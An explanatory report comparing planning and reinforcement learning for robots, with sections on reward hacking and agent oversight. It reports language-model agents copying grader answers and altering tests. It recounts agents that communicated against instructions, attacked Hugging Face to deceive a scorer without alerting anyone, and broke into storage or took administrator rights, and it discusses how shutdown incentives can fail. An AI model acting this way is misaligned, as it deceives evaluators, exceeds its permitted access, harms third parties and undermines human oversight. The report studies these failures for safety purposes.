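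*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made that test in simulation. The planner starts from several random plans for changing altitude and simulates each one using a wind forecast. It picks the best and improves it with up to 100 small adjustments, each in the direction that most reduces the balloon's predicted distance from the station. Replanning after every few actions limits the damage from a wrong forecast. Each simulated time step lasts three minutes, which leaves far more time to plan than on a racing drone.

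With the same wind information, the planner kept the simulated balloon in range for up to 24% longer than a learned controller derived from Loon's, or 1.8 extra hours per day. These figures imply that the learned controller kept it in range for about 7.5 hours per day, or 31% of the time, well below the 55% reported for Loon's balloons. The simulated winds may have been harder to navigate, or the learned controller may have been less suited to them. The planner needed no training but more computation during the flight. It also had the advantage of using the simulator's own equations for the balloon's motion, but planners with simplified physics and wind models still beat the learned controller. These studies do not report any repeat of the comparison with real balloons.

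### Training in a simulator as planning

The policies for the sprinkler field, drone racing and the balloon trials all learned in simulators, so they depended on a model of how sprinklers turn, how a drone responds to its motors or how a balloon rises. Running PPO in such a simulator therefore fits the definition of planning from a known model.

Song and colleagues' learned policy closely resembles the ACAS X table. In both cases, the main computation was finished before any flight, but Song and colleagues used PPO instead of value iteration and stored the result in a neural network. Value iteration averages over the transition probabilities, while PPO averages over samples drawn from them. For both methods, engineers supplied all the information about how the aircraft moves.

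A policy trained with PPO in a simulator depends on the simulator being accurate, although PPO never reads the model itself and the same program could in principle learn from a physical drone. That difference between the algorithms is real, but UCT, which is generally considered a planner, also only draws samples from a simulator.

Another objection is that learning needs a less accurate model. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) gives this as a reason for preferring RL to MPC in drone racing. Song and colleagues nevertheless measured their drone carefully, included its delays in the simulator, and varied only the quantities they could not measure well. Planners can allow for such variation too, as ACAS X does for pilots' responses. Swift's engineers used real flights to correct their simulator, so they were fitting a model to data before computing a policy from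 it.

These comparisons are between different ways of computing actions from a model that someone supplied or fitted, so none of them shows how learning from real accidents and successes compares with planning. A system can also use planning and RL in sequence. In *HJB-RL*, Nagami and Schwager (2021) solved a version of Bellman's equation for a simplified drone, trained a network to imitate the solution, and then improved the network by RL with the full physics. In a simulated race with 12 gates, the final network took 34.9 seconds on average, compared with 36.1 for the network that only imitated and 47.9 for a conventional trajectory planner. A policy that learned from scratch never finished the race.

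The first of two remaining practical differences is when the computing happens. A trained policy does nearly all of it before deployment, so it can respond in milliseconds where a search would need seconds. ACAS X gets the same benefit from its table, but a table would be impractical for the images in the sprinkler study, which contain about 61,000 numbers per step.

RL also does not need a model in closed form, meaning equations a solver can work with. Pasetsky and colleagues had to rewrite the balloon simulator so that a program could calculate gradients through it, whereas PPO can use any simulator that runs. Value iteration and gradient-based MPC do need such a model, but sampling planners such as UCT and the one Zhao and colleagues built do not.

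Learned policies are harder to adapt than planners when the task changes. Zhao and colleagues note that racing policies trained for one course tend not to generalise to others, while a planner can use new gate positions at its next step. A planner's objective is also easier to change. An engineer who wanted the sprinkler robot to keep a wider margin could change the search's scoring before the next crossing, but would have to retrain the learned policy, which originally took about 100 hours to train.

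## Learning on real machines and after deployment

The policies that flew racing drones and stratospheric balloons were trained in simulators and then used in real flight. Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the *reality gap*. Engineers can try to narrow it before deployment or let the robot keep learning from real trials.

### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between simulation and reality as a large number of separate errors. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend under load. They use simplified formulas for contact, so an object that stays in a simulated gripper may slip out of a real one. Simulated motors respond without the lag of real motors. Few simulators include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age, leaving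 the motors weaker than they were in simulation. Some errors grow after training because joints wear and motors heat up.

A policy can also score well in a simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, just as a planner exploits the errors in a learned model. Such a policy may be dangerous on the real machine.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the difference between a policy's reward in the simulator and its reward in the world. If the delivery robot practises with a blockage rate, q, of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.2, the corridor takes 5.6 minutes on average in the simulator and 7.2 in the building, so the performance gap is 1.6 minutes. The long route takes 10 minutes in both places, so its gap is zero, but the corridor is still the better choice. Making the performance gap as small as possible, which Aljalbout and colleagues define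 as the goal, therefore can't be the whole goal.

### Measuring, randomising and adapting

Engineers can correct a simulator using measurements from the real machine, a process called *system identification*. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes the procedure for a robot arm and hand. The engineers sent each joint wave-like position commands and recorded how it moved. They then replayed the commands in the simulator and adjusted each joint's stiffness and damping until the simulated movements matched the real ones.

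Tuning a simulator's parameters assumes that its equations are right and only the parameter values are wrong. If the equations treat a limb as rigid, no parameter values will make the limb bend. Engineers can then train a neural network to predict the simulator's remaining errors and correct for them. Aljalbout and colleagues cite a network of this kind that corrected the simulated aerodynamic forces on fast drones.

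Domain randomisation, which Song and colleagues used for their racing drone, instead trains the policy on many slightly different simulated machines. It assumes that the real machine resembles some of them and that one policy can do well on all of them. The second assumption can fail. If the delivery robot's simulator draws a new q between 0 and 1 for every trip, the corridor averages 12 minutes, so the learner settles on the long route. In a building where q is 0.2, that route takes 2.8 minutes longer per trip than the corridor. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes this effect as averaged behaviour that sacrifices performance for robustness, and *IDEA* (2026) adds that randomisation often slows training.

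A policy can also adapt online by using a record of the robot's recent movements to estimate current conditions, such as how slippery the floor is. This assumes that the simulator varied the right conditions during training, that their effects show up in that record, and that the robot has time to respond before it comes to harm. The policy can still be frozen while the robot's behavior changes, as when a delivery robot follows a fixed rule to switch routes after three blocked trips in a row.

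*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measuring physical parameters with randomising them during training, using a simulated pendulum whose mass and length the learner did not know. The learner estimated both values from up to 50 measuring runs, then trained either at those estimates or over a range of up to 50% on either side of them. All scores were negative, and scores closer to zero were better.

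Without measurements, a policy trained at the engineers' initial guess scored −771 on average. Randomising over every plausible mass and length during training, also without measurements, scored only −749, although the range included the true values. Five measuring runs raised the average score from −771 to about −420, and ten raised it to −344, close to the −337 reached after 50 runs. Once the learner had any measurements, training over the widest range lowered its score by 165 to 198 points.

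The test favoured measuring, because with the right two numbers the simulator could match the hidden pendulum exactly. Rizvi and Tomar note that two earlier studies seem to contradict theirs, but that the simulators in both could not represent the real system. They also note that their measuring runs used random motor commands, which would be risky on a real robot.

The two methods can be combined by using each where its assumption is reasonable. *AdaDexTrack* measured the joints of the arm and hand, which stay much the same from task to task, and randomised the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects the hand would hold.

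### Three systems that practise on real objects

Some robots now improve through real trials. They usually start with a *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy, a large neural network trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then use the trials to correct the policy's remaining mistakes.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the company Physical Intelligence. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. A network separate from the robot's policy learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. The training program uses these predictions to mark each recorded action as good or bad, then retrains the policy on all the marked actions. The policy also learns from the bad actions what to avoid. When the robot works, the program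 prompts the policy for good actions.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system for a robot arm with eight tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and hanging up a mug. FIND keeps the VLA policy frozen and trains a small network to add limited corrections to the robot's movements. The robot uses a correction only if the system predicts that it will help. A separate vision-language system identifies which tasks are possible given what is on the table. FIND then favours the ones that fail most often, so a task with a 40% success rate is six times as likely to be chosen as one with 90%.

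*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also adds corrections to a frozen policy, but only during the steps that usually fail. A task with five steps that each succeed 95% of the time has a 77% chance of success overall. If one of those steps succeeds only half the time, the chance falls to 41%, so most of the benefit comes from practising that step. Their system, PARTS, rewards the robot as soon as it completes the difficult step, even if it fails later in the task.

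| Task | Practice | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a shirt with the collar up (Amin and colleagues) | 1,200 attempts | Often failed | 97% |
| Eight tabletop tasks (Fang and colleagues) | 456 attempts over 6 hours in one typical run | 55% | 71.9% |
| Moving a cable to another socket (Su and colleagues) | 29 minutes | 50% | 95% |
| Sorting ten toy bricks (Su and colleagues) | 17 minutes | 54% of bricks | 82% of bricks |

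If no shirt-folding attempt ran past the 200-second limit, the 1,200 attempts took at most 67 robot-hours. The much shorter times for PARTS count only the robot's practice on the difficult steps, not resets, pauses for computation or the demonstrations used to train the starting policy. For the brick task, those demonstrations amounted to 10.7 hours of recordings. Su and colleagues also tested each policy on only 20 complete attempts per task.

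Su and colleagues report in their abstract that success on a two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%. These figures seem to average two measures, the share of bricks sorted and the success rate at putting earbuds into a charging case. If so, success with the earbuds rose from 10% to 40%, which matches the fourfold improvement they report for that task.

Practice also made some robots faster. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each, made without human corrections. At the harder task of assembling cardboard boxes, the robots completed fewer per hour after the first round of retraining, but about twice the original number after the second.

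### Who resets, scores and stops the robot

The learning algorithms did not produce these results alone. People or programs had to put the objects back, judge each attempt and deal with mistakes:

| Job | Amin and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting the scene | People | The robot carries on from the scene as it is; people helped 30 times in 6 hours | A program where the robot can do it, otherwise people |
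| Scoring attempts | People | A vision-language system | A program; people check its scores for the earbuds |
| Correcting movements | Operators take over in some attempts | Nobody | Nobody |

Resetting frees a robot from states it cannot escape, which would otherwise end the learning. Fang and colleagues reduced the need for resets by pairing tasks that reverse each other, so that after opening a drawer the robot could practise closing it. Even so, a person had to step in every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Of the 30 interventions, 21 were needed because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, seven because it could not separate objects, and two because an object was out of reach.

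Fang and colleagues chose a vision-language system as the scorer, which supplies the reward. In a test on 100 pairs of before-and-after images, it agreed with human judges every time. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 100 pairs right, and it would mislabel around 14 of the 456 attempts. The earbuds were harder to score because one that is properly in its slot looks the same as one resting on the case.

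Operators at Physical Intelligence took over during 360 of the 960 box-assembly attempts in each round. Their interventions can prevent serious failures and provide examples of how to recover. They also help with exploration, which otherwise comes only from the randomness in the policy's movements. The other two systems instead limit how far a correction can depart from the frozen policy, and PARTS ends an attempt that uses up its allotted movement. Neither paper specifies who would stop the arm in an emergency.

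For PARTS, people also identified the difficult steps before practice began and specified where each one started, which movements the learner could change and what counted as success. For the toy bricks, the learner could change only how far the gripper opened, and success meant lifting a brick 5 centimetres and holding it for a second.

### What commercial robots change during use

A robot that learns from experience may not change its policy while it works. Amin and colleagues describe a method that collects a batch of data, retrains the policy and repeats, rather than updating it in real time. One of their robots made espresso for 13 hours, but under this method it would not have improved from one cup to the next. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence offered customers a test version of a service for uploading data, retraining the company's policies and running them from its servers,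 which fits the same cycle.

Physical Intelligence has also worked on faster updates. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) covers learning precise steps during practice, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. According to Su and colleagues, the published method needs a person to hand control to the learner in every attempt, score the result and reset the scene.

AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a method that uses the experience of a whole fleet of robots to train one shared policy further.

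Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that 'learn on the job'*, which is based on a company media release, reports that workers can show a robot a task, watch it try and correct it on the spot. It also reports that the robots already tend 3D printers overnight. The phrase "learn on the job" remains vague because the article does not say whether a correction changes the policy immediately or becomes data for later retraining.

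None of these documents shows that a commercial robot changes its own policy while working unsupervised. Physical Intelligence's update cycle, the best documented, resembles that of ACAS X, whose engineers compute a new table and load it onto the aircraft. Both developers can test a policy before releasing it, which also matters for approval.

### When the corridor changes

Suppose the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips through the corridor when a new tenant's crates raise q from 0.2 to 0.5. How long it goes on using the corridor, at a loss of 2 minutes per trip, depends on how it learns. The table assumes that the robot makes 20 trips a day and that the change comes halfway through a 30-day month:

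| Robot | Further corridor trips | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | No limit | 2 minutes per trip |
| Averages all its past trips | 1,400 | 2,800 minutes |
| Retrained each month on that month's trips | 900 | 1,800 minutes |
| Learning rate of 0.1 | About 9 | About 18 minutes |

The second robot keeps learning, yet it takes 70 days to respond because 1,000 old trips outweigh the new ones. Its shrinking learning rate meets the conditions of the convergence theorem for Q-learning, but the theorem assumes that the environment stays the same. The third robot misses the change at the first retraining because that month's records mix 300 trips at the old rate with 300 at the new one, so the estimated q is 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.375.

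The last robot responds quickly to real changes, but also to bad luck. Before the crates arrived, its estimate for the corridor averaged 7.2 minutes. From there, three blocked trips in a row push the estimate above 10 minutes and send the robot to the long route. At q = 0.2, such a run occurs about once every 155 trips. A lower learning rate would make these false alarms rarer but delay the response to real changes.

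The frozen robot never makes this mistake. It could also respond to the crates if its makers had foreseen such changes and given it a rule for switching routes.

### Data the learner chooses for itself

Now suppose the tenant removes the crates. A robot that has switched to the long route won't discover this unless it still tries the corridor now and then, as it would under the ε-greedy rule.

As a similar safeguard, FIND's program gives every task a minimum chance of selection, so the robot keeps practising tasks it has mastered and can detect if it gets worse at them.

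Practice can also become too narrow. To save time, Su and colleagues began most earbud attempts from nearly the same arrangement of case and gripper. The learner could then learn corrections that worked from that arrangement but failed when the case was at a different angle. To counter this, the researchers periodically trained new networks on all the successful attempts so far and a sample of the failures. Without this step, the robot succeeded less often on the full task.

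### Forgetting what used to work

Training a neural network on new data can damage skills it already had. Su and colleagues tested a rival method, EXPO-FT, that retrains the VLA policy instead of adding corrections. On the cable task, successes fell from 10 out of 20 attempts to 4, and the robot sometimes failed to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before. This is weak evidence against EXPO-FT, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and because Su and colleagues ran the method without the human corrections it normally uses.

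FIND and PARTS keep the original policy frozen, which protects its skills but limits how much the robot can learn. Amin and colleagues instead start each round of retraining from the same original network and use all the data collected for the task so far. They found this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds.

However, old data can be misleading after a change. If the crates are there to stay, the delivery robot should give less weight to its 1,000 early trips. If they are there only on weekdays, it should keep those records and choose its route by the day of the week. It can learn that pattern only if the engineer includes the day in its state.

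### One policy on many robots

A fleet that shares its records learns faster than a single robot, because ten robots collect as many trips in a day as one does in ten days. But pooling can hide local differences. If the blockage rate is 0.2 in nine buildings and 0.5 in the tenth, the pooled rate is 0.23, and a shared policy that treats all buildings the same sends every robot through the corridor. The robot in the tenth building then loses 2 minutes per trip, even though its own records would have shown the higher rate.

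A shared policy also makes failures happen together. Suppose a hundred robots learn separately and each has a 1% chance of learning something dangerous. On average one robot will, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If they instead share one policy with a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, the average is still one robot, but there is a 1% chance that all hundred have the fault. A developer can limit the damage by giving each new policy to a few robots first, as long as the fault shows up before the rest of the fleet receives the policy.

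## When the objective is wrong

Better models and more practice help a system only if the number it maximizes matches what people want. That number can fail to match in three ways, and any of them could affect the delivery robot.

*Reward misspecification* means the designer wrote down the wrong goal, such as a reward based only on how many minutes the robot takes, with no term for the people in its way.

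In *reward hacking*, the system earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose a scanner at the office door credits the robot with a delivery each time it reads a parcel's tag. The robot could get credit for ten deliveries by carrying one parcel past the scanner ten times.

*Goal misgeneralisation* means that the reward was right, but the learned policy pursues something that coincided with the reward only in training. If a blue carpet led to the office in every training building, the robot may have learned to follow blue carpet. It would then take the parcels to the canteen in a building where the carpet leads there.

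Video games provide real examples. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level.

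| Failure | Recorded reward | Does a planner share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | High | Yes |
| Reward hacking | High | Only if its model contains the loophole |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Falls once the coincidence ends | No, if it plans from the stated objective |

A planner computes the best policy for whatever objective it receives, which is why the engineers of ACAS X had to revise its penalties nine times. A planner can exploit the scanner's counting rule only if its model includes that rule. If the model defines a delivery as a parcel left in the office, the planner will never find the trick. A learner that practises with the real scanner can find it even if nobody modelled the rule.

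Goal misgeneralisation comes from learning. If reaching the office and following the carpet earn the same rewards in every training building, the robot cannot learn from those rewards which goal its designer meant. A planner works from the stated objective in each new building, so the carpet's colour does not affect its goal.

### A robot that never sets out

The discount factor is also part of the objective, and a poor choice can make a planner give up on a goal it could reach. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts at position 0 on a line numbered 0 to 5 and has its goal at 5. Each step moves it one position forwards or backwards, and a step from position x costs x + 1. The whole journey therefore costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, with no further cost after the robot arrives. A backward step from position 0 leaves it where it is, at a cost of 1.

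Without discounting, the robot should clearly go, because staying costs 1 per step forever. With a discount factor γ, staying costs

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

and going costs

1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and about 11.4 for going, so a robot that minimizes it never leaves. At γ = 0.95, the costs are 20 and about 13.1, so the robot goes. Discounting reduces the large costs near the goal, but it reduces the endless series of small costs for staying much more.

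The fault is easy to miss in testing. At γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at position 2 does go to the goal, while one that starts at position 1 turns back. A discount factor that works for one distance can also fail for a longer one, as the table shows for a line that continues to position 10:

| Discount factor | Staying forever | Goal at position 5 | Goal at position 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 11.4 | 30.3 |
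| 0.95 | 20 | 13.1 | 40.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 14.6 | 51.8 |
| None | No limit | 15 | 55 |

Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a robot can either reach its goal or circle forever, some combination of costs and discount factor makes circling optimal. The result does not depend on learning, so a planner and a perfect learner would make the same mistake.

One proposal is that engineers optimize *truecost*, a quantity with a physical or financial meaning, such as time, energy or money, rather than invent rewards and adjust them until the algorithm behaves as they want. If a task has a goal, costs can stop accumulating when the goal is reached, so the total is finite without discounting. For tasks that repeat forever, the proposal uses the average cost per step.

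Maximizing the average reward per step can also require tuning a number, such as a bonus for arriving. Suppose the six-position robot receives this bonus each time it arrives and then returns to the start. A round takes six steps, including the return, and gives a total reward of the bonus minus 15. Staying put for six steps gives −6, so the robot sets out only if the bonus is more than 9. In other problems, too large a bonus makes a shorter route optimal despite its larger total penalty, because the robot can collect the bonus more often.

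Researchers who use RL can reply that discounting makes learning feasible. Each round of value iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, γ. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 90 at 0.95 and 459 at 0.99. A lower discount factor also reduces the random variation that later rewards add to what the learner is estimating.

They can defend *reward shaping*, the practice of adding intermediate rewards, on similar grounds. A learner that earns something only at the goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there. Careless shaping changes what the robot does, as in the sprinkler study, where more reward for progress and less for arriving led to more failures. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping is safe in this respect. It adds

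γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states, such as closeness to the goal. The robot gains by approaching the goal and loses by retreating, so the best policy stays the same. For that reason, this form of shaping cannot repair a bad discount factor, and the robot with γ = 0.9 would still stay at position 0.

Engineers can use both aids in training and then judge the finished policy by its undiscounted physical cost. This test would reveal the failure of the six-position robot, whose costs keep growing while it stands still. But some objectives can't be reduced to a physical cost. The designers of a collision avoidance system still have to choose how heavily to weigh a mid-air collision against a needless alert, because no physical unit measures both.

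### How often software agents cheat

Many software agents are language models. Developers often train them by RL on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. An agent can earn the reward by solving the problem, but sometimes also by changing the tests or copying an answer file it can access.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. The models worked on four kinds of task: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. A program recorded every command and file access and flagged runs that used a shortcut. In one task, the honest solution took about eight commands, but OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two commands.

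The table gives the percentage of attempts with at least one such exploit, for five of the models. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but required more honest work, with a median of 23 commands for a successful solution, compared with 12:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
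| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models started from the same base model, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by RL. The gap between their exploit rates is far too large to be chance, but Thaman acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the rest of their later training also differed. The rates for each kind of task are less reliable. The paper describes 60 scored steps per model for each kind, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet it lists rates for V3 between 0.4% and 0.8%.

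Thaman also reports that at all four companies in the study, the models that relied more on RL cheated more. This result depends partly on how one classifies the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a cheating rate of 3.9%, counts as relying more on RL than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rate of 0%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained partly with RL, so RL training doesn't always produce a high rate of cheating.

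Measuring the same model before and after RL gives better evidence of what RL caused. *Countdown-Code* (2026) did this with small open models trained first on examples and then by RL in an environment built to study reward hacking. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, rose from 3% after training on examples to 17% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 3% before either stage to 38% after both, so that increase does not isolate the effect of RL. These results show that reward hacking can carry over from the training environment to other tasks.

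*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training a model to have a particular character would prevent reward hacking. The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in its original form and in versions first trained to follow certain rules or values. All versions then went through RL on coding tasks with exploitable checks. The experiment measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking.

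The effects may extend beyond coding. Thaman cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model that learned to hack rewards during RL also showed deception and sabotage in some other evaluations. Some countermeasures reduced these behaviors.

Designers can remove many of the opportunities for exploits. Thaman restricted the agents' access to files, checked intermediate steps and made the grader stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 0.8% covers only exploits that the monitoring program could recognise, and none of the 13 models tested is among the most capable now available.

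### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which agents had to break into test programs through specified weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out the answers by other means but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way, so they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would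 help them deceive the scorer.

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The main motive was to learn how the scorer worked for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. Some also wanted to help the other agents. METR does not list harming Hugging Face as a motive.

These numbers are approximate. METR used AI agents to classify the motives, did not have time to check the results in detail, and notes that the two main motives are hard to separate. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling it a primary driver of the incident. According to both accounts, the agents misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

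The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but most continued anyway. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and the agent did not do so in any of them.

An attempt to deceive a scorer is reward hacking, even when it gains nothing. That description fits less well when agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only other agents, because a policy that maximises its own score would not take that risk. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because the models generalised from training in which agents were meant to work together. If so, this behaviour resembles goal misgeneralisation, because cooperation that had earned rewards in training continued where nobody wanted it.

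### What RL training can explain

Some of the cheating did earn rewards in training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a post a particular time, but its interface didn't allow this. It gained administrator rights, made the change from outside the interface and also received a reward.

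OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It concluded that rewarding the behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July. This is reasonable, since RL makes rewarded actions more likely, but the finding does not show how much of the incident RL caused. A stronger test would be to train the same model without rewarding the cheating and repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment.

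METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific RL runs reinforced such behaviour. Its work at OpenAI took six days, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

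The evaluation's design also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more time to work also tended to be more likely to join in.

An agent's behavior also depends on the software and instructions around it. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. RL may have made the agents more inclined to cheat, but impossible tasks, long working times and weak isolation gave them far more opportunity to do so.

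### Treating the objective as uncertain

Planners and learners normally treat the designer's reward as final. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed that the robot should treat the objective as uncertain. In their *assistance game*, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a belief over possible reward functions and updates it by observing the person's actions. The robot therefore faces a partially observable MDP in which the reward function is a hidden state, like the tiger's position in the tiger problem.

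*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same group, uses this idea to study when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the delivery robot could save 10 minutes by cutting through a laboratory. It believes with probability 0.7 that nobody would mind. Otherwise, it would disturb an experiment, which the staff would consider as bad as losing 20 minutes. Acting at once is worth

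0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows about the experiment and decides correctly, the shortcut goes ahead only when it is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7

The robot gains 6 minutes on average by letting the person stop it. The person's decision carries information that the robot lacks, so the robot benefits from deferring even without a rule that it must obey. More generally, suppose that waiting carries no penalty and the person always decides correctly. If U is the unknown value of the action, waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which is always at least as much as the robot can expect from acting at once or switching off.

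### Certainty, human error and wrong priors

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that its action is harmless. The last column below gives the rate of human error at which waiting stops being worthwhile, if the person is equally likely to stop a harmless shortcut and to allow a harmful one:

| Belief that the shortcut is harmless | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain | Tolerable error rate |
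|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% certain should defer even to a person who is wrong two times in five, but one that is 99% certain should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. If waiting for an answer takes a minute, a robot that is more than 95% certain does better by not asking, even if the person never makes a mistake.

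Defenders of the proposal can reply that a robot which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to ask. This is a good answer if the robot's certainty is justified. Suppose instead that its engineers made it 99% certain that a shortcut is harmless, when only 70% of such shortcuts are. With a one-minute wait, it calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts without asking the person, who could have corrected it. In fact, acting is worth only 1 on average, and waiting would have been worth 6.

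A prior can also leave out the true objective. If every reward function the robot considers ignores laboratory experiments, the robot can explain a person's attempt to stop it only as a mistake or as evidence about something else. Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in the set of possible reward functions can remove a robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Designers may forget the same things when writing a prior as when writing an ordinary reward. The proposal still helps when they realise that something may be missing, because they can give the robot a wide range of possibilities instead of a single guess.

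The calculation also assumes that the robot maximizes the person's reward. The agents in the July incident had enough information about what people wanted, at least on the main point, since many wrote that the attack was outside their task. More uncertainty about the objective would not have stopped an agent that recognized this and continued anyway.

Developers could try to use RL to train a policy to play an assistance game, but the learned policy might still misgeneralise. For example, if a person stands beside the off switch in every training run, the robot may learn to wait only when it can see someone there.

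## Keeping a learning system within safety limits

An engineer who cannot find the right penalty for every kind of harm can set a limit on harm and let the system maximize its reward within that limit. How well this protects against harm depends on whether the limit applies to the average run, to the share of runs that go badly, or to every run.

### Average, probability and every run

Suppose a robot's average damage per run must not exceed 1. Under one policy, the robot scratches a wall on every run, which counts as damage of 1. Under another, it does no damage in 999 of 1,000 runs but drives down the stairs in the remaining one, causing damage of 1,000. Both policies average 1, so both meet the limit.

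A limit on probability distinguishes the two policies. If damage above 10 may occur in at most one run in 10,000, the policy that sometimes drives down the stairs fails, because it does so ten times as often as the limit allows. However, damage of 1,000 and damage of a million count the same under such a limit. *Conditional value at risk* accounts for the size of the damage by averaging it over a fixed share of the worst runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, the average damage is 1 for the policy that scratches walls and 100 for the other.

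The strictest safety limits, such as "the robot never goes over the edge of the stairs", must hold on every run. No number of good runs can prove that a policy meets such a limit. A proof has to cover every possible outcome of the robot's actions, so it requires a model.

### Putting a price on violations

Most research on safe RL uses the *constrained MDP*, which adds a safety cost, c(s, a), and a limit, d, to an ordinary MDP. The safety cost is separate from the reward, unlike the costs in earlier sections. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in the standard form: the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose total safety cost is at most d on average.

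The usual solution attaches a price, λ, to the safety cost. This price is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the learner maximizes

reward − λ × (safety cost − d)

After each round of training, the program updates the price:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (measured safety cost − d)

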